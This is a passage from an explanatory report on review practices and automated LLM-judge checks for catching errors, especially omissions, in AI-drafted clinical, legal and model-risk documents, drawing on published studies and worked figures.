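A reviewer who reads an AI draft once and signs it will probably miss many of its errors. Reviewers can instead compare each statement with its source, list the important facts before reading the draft, repeat the work independently, bring in a second reader or recalculate the figures. Their employers can plant errors in drafts to measure how well these practices work. Much of the evidence comes from two older kinds of work, medical dictation and data extraction for systematic reviews. A systematic review combines the results of many studies of one question. Researchers copy facts and figures from each article into a form, much as a paralegal copies terms from a lease into an abstract.

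### Two rounds of review for dictated notes

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes at two US health organisations. Physicians dictated the notes, software turned the recordings into text, professional transcriptionists corrected the text, and the physicians signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own careful transcription of the recording. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how a reader interpreted the note.

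| Version | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one | Discharge summaries with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software text | 468 | 63.6% | 90.7% |
| After the transcriptionist | 41 | 14.7% | 16.0% |
| Signed by the physician | 21 | 7.8% | 8.0% |

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI scribes, attributes the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% to human review. Transcriptionists made most of the difference, cutting the number of clinically significant errors by 91%. Physicians then removed about half of the remaining errors. This doesn't prove that transcriptionists are better reviewers, because the physicians only got the errors that the transcriptionists had missed. But the transcriptionists had the recording, and correcting text was their whole job. Half of the physicians signed more than 23 hours after the text came back, probably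 with only their memory to check it against.

Some physicians seem to have barely read their notes before signing them. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a blank between question marks for the physician to fill in, and 16 signed notes still had these marks. In three of these notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

A hospital shouldn't expect the same two rounds of review to work as well on AI drafts. Speech software often produces nonsense that is easy to spot, such as a patient "driving an Academy" instead of a Camry. One error in the study was less obvious, more like those in AI drafts. A physician dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "as needed", and the software dropped the last two words. Neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored them.

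### Checking each statement against a linked passage

Some drafting tools link each statement to the source passage meant to support it. The reviewer compares the name, number, date, verb and any condition in the statement with those in the passage. This can catch altered facts, wrong attributions and lost qualifications, and it exposes an unsupported addition if the linked passage is irrelevant. It can't catch omissions, because information left out of the draft has no link to check.

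*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that links in tools such as ChatGPT and NotebookLM give access to the source, but the reader must still decide whether it supports the statement. Links might do harm if people treat them as proof and never open them.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system. Some of its answers were wrong, and some came with an explanation, clickable sources or both. Explanations made people more likely to rely on its answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to rely on right answers and less likely to rely on wrong ones, which is what a hospital or law firm would want.

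*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a chatbot's claims about data. In each of two experiments, 90 people judged the accuracy of claims that came with citations to the underlying analysis, with computer code or with neither. When every claim was correct, people tended to rate claims with citations as more accurate than claims without any explanation. When some claims were wrong, people appeared to rate the wrong ones as less accurate if they had citations. If citations only made people more trusting, people should have rated the wrong claims as more accurate too.

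However, these were members of the public judging short claims, which is different from correcting a document. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 researchers edit AI-written text about scientific papers using two interfaces. One had ordinary citations. The other matched individual claims in the text with claims in the papers, and showed which of the text's claims lacked support and what the text had left out. The researchers trusted the AI less with the more detailed interface, but they didn't change more of its text. The study measured the amount of text changed, so it could easily have missed a small but important correction. Still, Martin-Boyle and colleagues think that time pressure and a cluttered screen kept people from acting on their doubts.

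The most relevant trial, and the least encouraging, tested Data Abstraction Assistant, software that links each item on a data-extraction form to its place in the article. The trial's protocol, *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, counts both omissions and wrong entries as errors. Twenty-six pairs of people each extracted data from six articles. When one person extracted the data and the other verified it without the software, the error rate was 16%. With the links, it was 17%, a difference that chance could explain, and the work took about 20 minutes longer per article. Part of the extra time probably went into creating the links by hand, which a drafting tool can do automatically.

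Bad links to sources also waste time. In a study of eight people, *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found that participants often went back to keyword searches when a source passage was missing or inadequate. One passage named a police officer under the heading "Use of force details" but left it unclear whether he had used force.

Links therefore don't seem to make reviewers careless, but they probably don't raise catch rates by themselves. Their main advantage is that opening a linked passage is quicker than searching a chart or lease for it. A reviewer also has to look for any later document that changes the passage, such as the amendment to the invented lease.

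### Checking the important items in full and sampling the rest

Few reviewers have time to check every statement this way. Clinical trial monitors have the same problem when they compare the data that a hospital reports with its patients' medical records, a practice called source data verification. Checking every value is expensive, so many trial sponsors concentrate on the data that matter most for patients' safety and the trial's main result.

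Reviewers of AI drafts could divide the work as clinical trials do. They would check every drug, allergy, test result, date and follow-up instruction in a discharge summary; every amount, deadline and termination right in a lease abstract; and every failed test and limit on use in a model-risk memo. They would then check a random sample of everything else. The method's use in clinical trials does not prove that it works on AI drafts.

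Physicians may already check the medications in a draft closely and skim the rest. In Zhou and colleagues' study, physician review reduced the number of medication errors of any severity from 15 to 6, but the number of errors about physical examinations stayed at 15, though these numbers are small.

Checking a small sample of a document's fields can easily miss errors. Suppose an abstract has 40 fields, and the reviewer checks the 12 most important and a random 7 of the other 28. If one of the 28 is wrong, the reviewer has a 25% chance of finding it. If three are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is 59%. A reviewer who finds an error in the sample should therefore check the remaining fields, but those fields may contain errors even if the sample has none.

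Samples are more informative when combined across many documents. After 50 abstracts, the reviewer will have checked 350 of the less important fields. The reviewer should find three or four errors if 1% of fields are wrong and about 35 if 10% are, a large enough difference to tell a good tool from a bad one.

The sample also guards against a poor choice of priorities. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (2026) compared people abstracting charts alone with people using AI assistance. Both groups were accurate on prominent facts such as disease type, but those working alone did worse on less prominent ones such as family history of cancer. The article suggests that a lone reviewer may stop at the first plausible value. That habit would also be dangerous with drug doses, because the first dose in a chart is often out of date.

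### Listing the facts before reading the draft

To catch omissions, a reviewer can list what the reader will need from the record before opening the draft, then tick off each item as they find it in the draft. For the invented patient with the bleeding ulcer, the list would include "apixaban stopped on day 3; restart only after gastroenterology review; no review yet". With this list, the reviewer would catch the draft that left out the order to stop and, if they had written down the condition for restarting, the draft that said only that she was to restart the drug.

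A draft can influence what a reviewer looks for, as the AI prompts seem to have done in the breast-screening experiment. Reviewers who list what matters before reading the draft should therefore be less likely to miss an omission, though that experiment didn't test lists.

There is better evidence that ordinary checking misses omissions. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025), people checked data that older versions of Claude had extracted for six systematic reviews. Afterwards, 91.0% of the data were correct, compared with 89.0% when people did all the work themselves. Missing items were the most common error with both methods. Data-extraction forms have a space for each item, so a gap should be easier to notice than in the prose of a discharge summary.

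*CARE* (2026) describes a small pilot study that measured omissions more directly. Three clinicians read source texts alongside AI summaries, marked important source sentences missing from the summaries, and edited the summaries. When software suggested possible gaps, the share of omissions that the clinicians themselves found rose by 9.9 percentage points, but chance could explain the increase. Even with this help, they neither removed nor rewrote 44% of the hallucinated sentences. All three co-authored the study, so they presumably knew what kinds of errors to expect.

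The clinicians spent about eight seconds per sentence of source text. At that pace, a 500-sentence chart would take 67 minutes to read, so a ward doctor can't build the list from the whole chart. It is more realistic to use the medication record, recent results, the latest plan and any specialist advice. The doctor who treated the patient can start from memory, but should then check the list against the record. Standard headings, such as "drugs stopped" and "results still to come", would help the doctor remember items that are easy to forget.

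### Doing the work twice and comparing

In independent abstraction, someone who hasn't seen the AI draft fills in the same fields from the source. A colleague or a simple program lists the differences between the two versions, and someone resolves each one by checking the source. This can catch every type of error, but only where the two versions differ. For example, if both versions leave out a lease amendment that changed the rent, they will show the same wrong rent and the comparison won't flag it.

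In the Data Abstraction Assistant trial, independent abstraction by two people had an error rate of 15%, compared with 16% for ordinary verification. Combining the trial's time differences shows that independent abstraction took about 66 minutes longer per article. The researchers concluded that it may be necessary only for complex items.

Cross-checking can leave many errors uncorrected. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 100 people extract data on side effects from published trials and then cross-check their work. The error rate per trial fell by about a third, from 64.65% to 44.88% for drug trials and from 59.90% to 39.54% for trials of other treatments. This is only a before-and-after comparison, because everyone cross-checked and random assignment determined only which kind of trial people started with. An earlier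 preprint of the study by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023) reports that the participants were postgraduate students, who may make more mistakes than experienced reviewers. Both versions suggest that a third person may need to extract the data.

The extraction studies give only limited support to the argument that reviewers should work independently because people who see the machine's answer first will simply accept it. Gartlehner and colleagues found that people who checked the AI's answers were at least as accurate as people who started from scratch. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers were right 85% of the time with AI suggestions and 80% without them, and their time per item fell from 113.9 seconds to 83.3. Two people are too few for a firm conclusion. Peng, Fan and colleagues (2025) have published a plan for a randomised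 trial, *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction*.

Extraction may be unusually safe from automation bias because reviewers know their job is to verify, and each field usually has one definite answer. A doctor signing the last summary of a shift has neither advantage. For most documents, it seems sensible to reserve independent abstraction for a few complicated fields where errors would be costly, such as rent increases, renewal deadlines and termination rights.

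### Adding a second reader

If one reader misses two-thirds of the errors and a second reader has the same miss rate, both will miss ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9 of them, or 44%, provided they miss errors independently. If some errors are hard for everyone, the second reader helps less.

| Assumption | Missed by one reader | Missed by two | Missed by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers miss errors independently | 67% | 44% | 30% |
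| Nobody can see half of the errors, and each reader misses a third of the others | 67% | 56% | 52% |
| All readers miss the same errors | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The middle row is probably the most realistic if everyone reads the draft without opening the record, because they will all miss an omission or a plausible wrong dose. In the earlier example, doctors who caught a third of the errors in 31 faulty notes signed about 21 of those notes. A second independent reader would reduce this to about 14, and a second reader who shared the first's blind spots, as in the middle row, would reduce it to about 17.

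Two readers may also each be less careful than one working alone, because each can assume the other will find any errors. If each missed three-quarters of the errors instead of two-thirds, the pair would miss at least 56%.

Giving the readers different jobs should help. One can look for the source of each statement in the draft, while the other lists the important facts in the record and looks for them in the draft. A pharmacist and a doctor would also tend to notice different errors. The transcriptionists and physicians in Zhou and colleagues' study had different knowledge, which may be one reason the physicians still found errors after the transcriptionists had edited the text.

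Comparing the errors two readers find can also give a rough estimate of how many both missed. Zhou and colleagues had two people independently mark errors in 33 notes. Both found 171 errors, and only one found another 158. Zhou and colleagues report that each missed 21.7% of the errors the other found, but these counts imply about 32%. If the two missed errors independently, both missed about 36 more. The true number would be higher if some errors were hard for both to see. Most of the errors that only one person found were minor changes to ordinary words, so the two may have been more reliable on clinical facts.

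### Recalculating every figure

Recalculation catches wrong totals, rates, dates and units, including some that look reasonable. The reviewer has to take the inputs from the source, not the draft. In the invented lease, recalculating the year 5 rent from the abstract's 3% increases would only confirm the wrong figure.

Reviewers can also check the figures in a memo against each other. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans, of which 200 defaulted. Its model flagged 100 loans as risky, and 80 of those defaulted. The model's precision, the share of flagged loans that defaulted, is 80 ÷ 100, or 80%. Its recall, the share of defaults that it flagged, is 80 ÷ 200, or 40%. A draft that gives a recall of 80% has probably swapped the two, which would make a model that misses most defaults look good. A similar calculation shows that the default rate in Okpala and colleagues' article can't be right.

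Recalculation can also prevent false alarms. The heart surgeons who marked down correct AI summaries could have confirmed that the summaries were right by counting the days since the operation.

Arithmetic is the main argument for this practice, which takes little effort if the reviewer has a spreadsheet. It can't detect figures that are consistent but come from the wrong model version or the wrong patient, so the reviewer also has to check the label on each input.

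### Planting errors to measure the reviewers

A department can measure its own catch rate by planting errors. This can show which kinds of error people miss and whether a new review practice helps, though it doesn't directly find real errors. Raka and colleagues' untested training plan starts trainees on one obvious type of error, moves them on to subtler ones, and scores each type separately.

The planted errors should include omissions and lost qualifications, because a test made up of easy errors such as misspelt drug names would overstate how well reviewers perform. Some drafts should have no planted errors, so that the department can also count false alarms. The department must also ensure that no planted error reaches a patient or client. Past cases are safest, although reviewers may be more careful if they know it is a test. With live drafts, the software would have to restore the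 correct text before anyone could sign.

Small tests are nearly useless for judging individual reviewers. If a reviewer catches five of ten planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 24% to 76%. If they catch 50 of 100, the interval is 40% to 60%. Most departments would do better to pool all reviewers' results to compare practices. For example, they could ask reviewers to list the facts first for a random half of the drafts, then compare how many planted omissions they catch in each half.

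### How much of the time saved can review use up?

Carefully checking an AI draft can easily take longer than the AI saved. Raka and colleagues cite a study of 8,581 clinicians in which those who adopted an ambient scribe spent an average of 13 minutes less in the record system per eight scheduled hours. In a day of 16 half-hour appointments, that is about 49 seconds per patient. One more minute of review for each note would add 16 minutes, three more than the scribe saved. The study's trainee doctors saved 94 minutes, so they have more time to check notes against the source, and they may also need that check more because they have less experience.

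O'Kane and colleagues report that editing alone took an average of 4.5 minutes per draft note in simulations. In the Stanford pilot, AI drafts of discharge summaries saved physicians an average of 2.9 minutes, so an additional five-minute check would make the task about two minutes longer than without the AI.

The balance is better for long documents with definite fields. Gartlehner and colleagues found that AI extraction with a human check saved a median of 41 minutes per study. *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* found a much smaller saving with ExaCT, a text-mining tool. Extracting the data by hand took a median of 16.4 minutes per article, and checking and correcting the tool's version took 13.8 minutes. Checking a colleague's work took 8.0 minutes, probably because it needed fewer corrections.

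The tool saved far more time when it replaced a person. For all 75 articles, two people needed 32.3 hours to extract and verify the data, while one person needed 17.9 hours to check the tool's version. But about three-quarters of that saving came from dropping the second person's check. A law firm that replaces a paralegal with an AI draft and keeps a single reviewer also gives up a second person's check to save time.

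A check that takes more time than the AI saved may still be worthwhile, because documents that doctors and lawyers write themselves also contain errors and may not be checked this way. But a manager who assumes that someone checks every draft against its source should subtract the checking time from the drafting time saved. If there is no time to check even the important items, it would be safer not to use the draft.

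### Three review sequences

The sequences below combine these practices. "Tested elsewhere" means that an experiment or comparison on other material is relevant to the step, even if the result was mixed. "Reasoned" means that the step is based on argument. The order of the steps is also reasoned.

For a **discharge summary**, the signing doctor can do most of the work:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
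| 1. Before opening the draft, list the diagnoses and any doubts about them, drugs started, stopped or changed, allergies, results still to come and follow-up. | Reasoned |
| 2. Look for each item in the draft, including its conditions, and add what is missing. | Reasoned |
| 3. Check every drug, dose, allergy, result and instruction against its source passage. | Tested elsewhere: sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, but links didn't reduce extraction errors |
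| 4. Look in later notes for changes to any of these. | Reasoned |
| 5. Recalculate dates, lengths of treatment and doses based on weight. | Reasoned |
| 6. Check a few other sentences at random, and all of them if one is wrong. | Reasoned |
| 7. If the patient takes a high-risk drug such as a blood thinner, ask a pharmacist to check the medication section against the record. | Tested elsewhere: a second round of review roughly halved the remaining errors in dictated notes |

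For a **lease abstract**, the reviewer first has to establish which documents count:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. List the lease, amendments, side letters and exhibits by date, and note which clauses each one changes. | Reasoned |
| 2. Have someone who hasn't seen the draft abstract the rent, renewal and termination terms. | Tested elsewhere: slightly fewer errors than verification, at a high cost in time |
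| 3. Compare the two versions and settle each difference from the documents. | Tested elsewhere: cross-checking cut errors by about a third |
| 4. Check the other important fields against their clauses, including "may" and "shall", exceptions, caps and units. | Tested elsewhere, with the same mixed results for links |
| 5. Search the documents for any important term that the draft leaves blank or reports as absent. | Reasoned |
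| 6. Recalculate the rent for every year from the terms now in force. | Reasoned |
| 7. Sample the remaining fields and keep a running count of errors across abstracts. | Reasoned |

For a **model-risk memo**, the reviewer also has to confirm that the work took place:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Before reading the draft, list the model version, the tests that the bank requires and any unresolved findings from earlier validations. | Reasoned |
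| 2. Open the output of each test and confirm that it ran on the right version and data. | Reasoned |
| 3. Trace every figure in the draft to that output, including its label, period and unit. | Tested elsewhere, with the same mixed results for links |
| 4. Recalculate the main figures and check that they are consistent with each other. | Reasoned |
| 5. For each favourable conclusion, find evidence other than the developers' own claim. | Reasoned |
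| 6. Have a second validator start from the failed tests and unresolved findings and check how the draft describes each one. | Tested elsewhere: second reviewers removed errors from dictated notes, but the different starting point is reasoned |

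## Can automated checks find what a reviewer misses?

Automated checks can find some of these errors, but in the largest test of omissions, the better methods caught only 25% to 37%. An ordinary program can compare drugs, dates and figures with a database. Checking prose requires an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare a draft with its source record and report errors. LLM judges are much better at finding incorrect statements in a draft than at finding omissions.

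### Checks that need no language model

Most source records include some structured data, meaning separate fields for items such as drug, dose and date of birth. A program can compare a draft with these fields and will give the same result every time. The two AUCs below come from Okpala and colleagues' validation log, and the other examples are invented.

| What the program compares | Error it would catch | Error it would pass |
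|---|---|---|
| Drugs and doses in a discharge summary with the hospital's medication list | Apixaban 5 mg instead of 2.5 mg | "Restart apixaban", without "only after gastroenterology review" |
| Names, ages and dates with the registration record | An age that is three years out | An old plan presented as the final one |
| Rents in a lease abstract with the increases the abstract states | A wrong figure for year 5 | A correct calculation from a clause that an amendment replaced |
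| Metrics in a model-risk memo with the test output | An AUC of 0.823 instead of 0.766 | A failed test described as a limitation |

These programs can also find omissions if they start from the database, for example by requiring every drug on the medication list to appear in the summary. But they can't detect the omission of a fact that has no database field, such as the reason for stopping a drug. The check also depends on the list being right. If the ward stopped apixaban on day 3 but nobody removed it from the list, the program would wrongly flag a draft that says it was stopped. Different names for one drug, such as paracetamol and acetaminophen, will also cause false alarms unless the program has a table of equivalents.

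In the audit of three scribes, perfect checks on patient identities and dates would have cleared about a fifth of the faulty notes. Checks on drugs and doses could clear more, but only if someone had already entered the new prescriptions as structured data.

Keeping the model from writing these items at all is safer still. The developers in Taiwan did this by displaying the recorded vital signs directly.

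### A benchmark with known omissions

An LLM judge receives the source record, the draft, and a question such as "Does the transcript support everything in this note?", and returns a verdict or a score. Speed is a large part of the appeal. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes one that took 22 seconds to rate a summary of patient records, compared with about 10 minutes for a physician. Its ratings agreed well with the physicians' (0.818, where 1 is perfect). But these were ratings of quality, and a summary can get a good rating even if it omits an allergy.

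*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, from the team behind the three-scribe audit, tested how well judges detect omissions. The researchers needed notes in which they knew exactly what was missing. They couldn't assume that clinicians' notes were complete, because all 98 of the notes they checked from two public collections differed materially from their own transcripts, by an average of 10.7 points in one collection and 7.1 in the other. They therefore built pairs of notes in three steps:

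1. A model listed the facts in each consultation's transcript without receiving any note, and three further model calls checked the list. In a test on consultations the researchers had written themselves, this recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had listed.
2. The researchers corrected the consultation's note against the list to produce a clean version.
3. They made a second version with one fact removed. Models from different families then checked that the fact was gone and that the note still read naturally.

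Facts were hard to remove completely because nearly a third of them appeared more than once in a note. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed the check, and the researchers discarded those pairs. The final benchmark has 500 pairs. The flawed note lacks a fact in 298 of them and has an added or altered fact in the other 202. The main results use 495 pairs, including 293 with omissions.

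### Near chance on omissions

The researchers tested eight simple judges, all running on the same GPT-family model. Some judges checked only that the transcript supported the note, while others also looked for missing information. They either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and they ran either once or eight times. Each judge assessed the two notes in a pair separately, and its result was the share of pairs in which it rated the flawed note worse. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

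The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The table shows four of the judges and the share of single notes each one flagged.

| What the judge checked and how | Score: added or altered facts | Score: omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
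| Support only, 0 to 10, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and missing information, yes or no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and missing information, 0 to 10, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The last two columns matter most to a hospital, which has only one version of each note. The third judge is less useful than it seems because it also flags about a third of the clean notes.

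Omissions are probably harder for the judge to detect because they leave no text to examine. Fu and colleagues (2025), whom the study cites, found a similar weakness outside medicine. Models given an original and an edited document were good at finding insertions but much worse at finding deletions. Marking where text was missing helped, but doing so requires already knowing where the omissions are.

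### Why rewording the prompt did not help

The prompt for the commercial judge made by Composo, the researchers' company, stated that omissions were not errors. Deleting that statement lowered the judge's score on omissions from 0.518 to 0.505. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised the score to 0.556 and the share of omissions caught from 13.1% to 25.6%, while the false alarm rate stayed at 12.1%. This was the most successful wording change, but 0.556 is still close to what guessing would achieve, and the researchers consider a false alarm rate above 10% too high for practical use.

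They also had software rewrite prompts and keep the versions that did better on 20 consultations. One rewritten prompt gained 5.2 percentage points on those 20, then did 2.3 points worse than the original on 47 new consultations. Another gained almost nothing on the new consultations. A hospital that tunes a prompt on a few dozen of its own notes could mistake luck for improvement in the same way.

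When the researchers let one of the simple judges reason at length before answering, its score on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.670 on a subset of the pairs. Its score on added and altered facts also rose, so the gap between the two scores remained.

### Listing the facts, then checking each one

A larger improvement came from replacing the question "Is anything missing?" with many small ones, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" The first method does this in separate steps:

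1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without receiving the note.
2. Another model removes unsupported and repeated items and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. About 38 facts remain.
3. The judge decides whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent in the note.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The last step is easy to get wrong. On a measure of how many facts they contained, clean notes averaged 95.3% and notes with an omission 92.9%. The gap is small because one missing fact in 38 hardly changes an average. On 47 consultations, a cut-off based on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule in step 4 caught 20.6% from the same verdicts, with the same false alarm rate.

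The second method is a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts and check them before giving a score from 0 to 10. The automatic rewriting had produced this prompt earlier, but it worked well only when the researchers let the model reason. They ran the prompt three times on each note and flagged the note if at least two scores were below 10.

| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
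| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% (72 of 293) | 36.9% (108 of 293) |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False alarm rate | 2.7% (3 of 112) | 6.2% (7 of 112) |
| Score on added or altered facts | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its importance | A score below 10 |
| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

The first method is weak at catching additions because an invented diagnosis doesn't remove any real fact. A hospital that uses it would need a second judge to check for unsupported statements. The second method costs less to run, but when it flags a note, the doctor still has to go through the whole note again.

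Most of the first method's advantage seems to come from judging the facts one at a time. When the researchers gave a simple judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its result rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list brought it to 0.786. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* also scores clinical summaries by whether they contain particular facts. It uses a panel of LLM judges and concludes that such a panel can reliably replicate expert judgment.

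The evidence for the two methods comes mostly from the people who built them. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the first method and the best simple judge disagreed, and he sided with the first method on all ten, but he is one of the study's authors. He also re-graded ten facts that had triggered flags because the software graded them critical. Without knowing the software's grades, he called only one of them critical. After reconsidering, he raised that to six, though he thought all ten mattered clinically.

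The study had no human reviewers either, so it can't show how many of the flagged omissions a doctor would have caught. It cites a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. People may therefore not share the automated judges' particular difficulty with omissions, although that simulation was small.

### The omission that defeats both methods

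In 57 of the 293 notes, the researchers removed a fact's main statement but left a full restatement elsewhere. For example, a note's allergy section might no longer mention penicillin while its plan still says "avoid penicillin because of previous rash". The first method flagged none of these notes, and the second flagged four (7.0%), which is about its false alarm rate.

Whether this should count as an omission is debatable, since the note still contains the fact and a careful reader will find it. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full benchmark, the restatement was under a different heading, and a doctor who has to prescribe quickly may read only the allergy section. The researchers suggest checking each section separately but haven't tested this.

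### How often a flag is right

The value of a flag depends on how common omissions are. In the three-scribe audit, 87 of the 565 notes (15.4%) had a verified omission. The next table illustrates this by applying the benchmark's rates to 1,000 hypothetical notes, 154 with an omission and 846 without.

| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 154 × 24.6% = 38 | 154 × 36.9% = 57 |
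| False alarms | 846 × 2.7% = 23 | 846 × 6.2% = 52 |
| Share of flags that are right | 38 ÷ 61 = 62% | 57 ÷ 109 = 52% |
| Notes with an omission that the check passes | 116 | 97 |
| Share of unflagged notes with an omission | 12.4% | 10.9% |

Flags would be well worth following up, because at least half would be correct. A clean result would give the reviewer little reassurance, since it would lower the chance of an omission only from 15.4% to 12.4% or 10.9%, depending on the method. Flags would become less reliable if scribes improved. If only 5% of notes had an omission, about 32% of the first method's flags and 24% of the second's would be correct.

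The rates were very different on real notes. The researchers ran both methods on the 87 notes with a verified omission and on 174 notes in which the audit had confirmed no error. The first method flagged 51.7% of the notes with an omission and 22.4% of the others. The second flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. At those rates, only about 30% of the first method's flags and 26% of the second's would be correct. These figures may be too low, because the audit's strict standard excluded arguable omissions, and some of the apparent false alarms may have been flags for those omissions.

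The main problem is that the benchmark's flawed notes each lack one fact, while real notes often lack several that a judge might consider important. When the researchers used the real notes to choose a new cut-off for the single prompt, the prompt caught 32.2% of the omissions with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. It would probably do slightly worse on new notes, because the researchers chose and tested the cut-off on the same notes. At the original cut-off, the false alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, so a hospital would have to set its own cut-off for the product it uses.

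The first method flagged 45 of the 87 real notes with a verified omission. In 34 of those 45, the flag identified the same missing fact as the audit, according to a rough comparison of the wording.

### Checking a hospital summary against the chart

A discharge summary is harder to check than a consultation note because its source is a whole chart. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks whether the chart supports the summary. A language model splits the summary into short statements and the chart into short facts. For each statement, the system retrieves up to 50 related facts. The model then labels the statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed" and gives a reason.

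In one example, an AI-written summary listed worsening septic shock as the reason a patient was intubated (had a breathing tube put into the windpipe). VeriFact labelled this "not supported" because, according to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure. A reviewer who checked only whether the patient was intubated would have missed the false reason.

To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians labelled statements from the summaries of 100 intensive-care patients, with three clinicians per statement. According to Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*, it agreed with the clinicians on 93.2% of statements in the final study, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%.

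This doesn't establish that VeriFact checks better than a clinician. The preprint shows that the comparison mixes whole sentences with single claims. Its best result for VeriFact, a slightly lower 92.7%, is for whole sentences from AI-written summaries, on which clinicians agreed with each other 84.7% of the time. The clinicians' 88.5% agreement is for single claims, on which VeriFact reached 88.8%. Chung and colleagues also compared VeriFact with the clinicians' majority verdict, which is more stable than a single clinician's.

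High agreement can also hide poor detection of errors. If clinicians label 90 of every 100 statements as supported, a program that approves everything will match their labels on 90% of statements while catching none of the unsupported ones. Statements that someone doubts are also harder to judge. When at least one clinician labelled a statement from an AI-written summary "not supported", the clinicians agreed with each other only about a third of the time.

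VeriFact doesn't check for omissions, and it treats the chart as true. It would probably approve the planted diagnoses in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because they were in the chart. It might also approve a plan that has since been replaced. The system worked about equally well whether the retrieved facts were sorted by date or by relevance. Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge makes little use of timing.

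VeriFact may also flag corrections that doctors make to an AI draft from memory. For summaries that doctors had written, agreement on single claims was only 79.2%, even with the two negative labels combined, partly because the doctors knew things that weren't in the available notes.

Despite these limits, automated checks could save a lot of time. The clinicians spent 1,618 hours on about 13,300 statements, or roughly 2.4 minutes each time one of them labelled a statement. At that pace, checking a 30-statement summary by hand would take 73 minutes. The clinicians didn't know the patients, so a ward doctor would be faster, but hardly fast enough to check every statement.

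### Past replies as a guide

To help their automated judge check AI-drafted replies to patients, Chen and colleagues gave it clinicians' answers to similar messages. The software searched Stanford's archive for up to five of these messages, matched by doctor, department and specialty. A physician then labelled the errors in 100 drafts for comparison.

| | Without past replies | With past replies |
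|---|---|---|
| Drafts where the judge's error labels matched the physician's exactly | 33 | 50 |
| Physician's 102 error labels that the judge also gave | 30 | 59 |
| Labels that only the judge gave | 102 | 75 |
| Drafts flagged (physician: 57) | 43 | 36 |

With the past replies, the judge correctly identified nearly twice as many errors, but more than half of its labels still didn't match the physician's. The judge also reported communication problems in 32 drafts, twice as many as the physician did. The comparison labels all came from one physician, who might disagree with colleagues about tone.

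Past replies show how clinicians usually answer, so they can help catch a draft that omits a standard warning. They are less useful for checking facts about one patient, since other people's messages won't show that this patient stopped apixaban on day 3. They can also be out of date, and a judge that relied on last year's replies might approve outdated vaccination advice.

### Do the drafting and checking models share blind spots?

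A hospital may find it convenient to have one model write and check drafts, but a model that filled a gap with the usual dose may also fail to flag that dose when it checks the draft. In *LegalHalluLens*, a debate between copies of one model left the number of wrong clauses almost unchanged. But in the VeriFact preprint, a single Llama model both wrote and judged the summaries, and it still caught the false reason for the intubation. A model can detect some of its own errors, though the preprint doesn't show whether another model would have detected more.

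Using a different model family doesn't remove the weakness on omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two of the simple judges scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered facts when they ran on a Gemini model, but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. The choice of model still matters, because one of these Gemini judges caught about 20% of omissions with a false alarm rate of 2.1%, better than any of the eight GPT judges. Part of the difference may be due to reasoning, which the researchers could not switch off completely for Gemini.

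A direct test would have two model families write drafts from the same records and then each check both sets. If models in the same family share blind spots, each family should catch fewer errors in its own drafts than the other family does. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) already provides data for half of this test, with verdicts from Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on the same Llama-written summaries.

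Until there is a clearer answer, it seems sensible to check drafts with a model from a different family than the one that wrote them, provided it performs at least as well on the hospital's own notes as a checker from the same family. A weaker checker could easily be worse overall, even if it catches some errors that a same-family model would miss.

### Does a clean result make reviewers careless?

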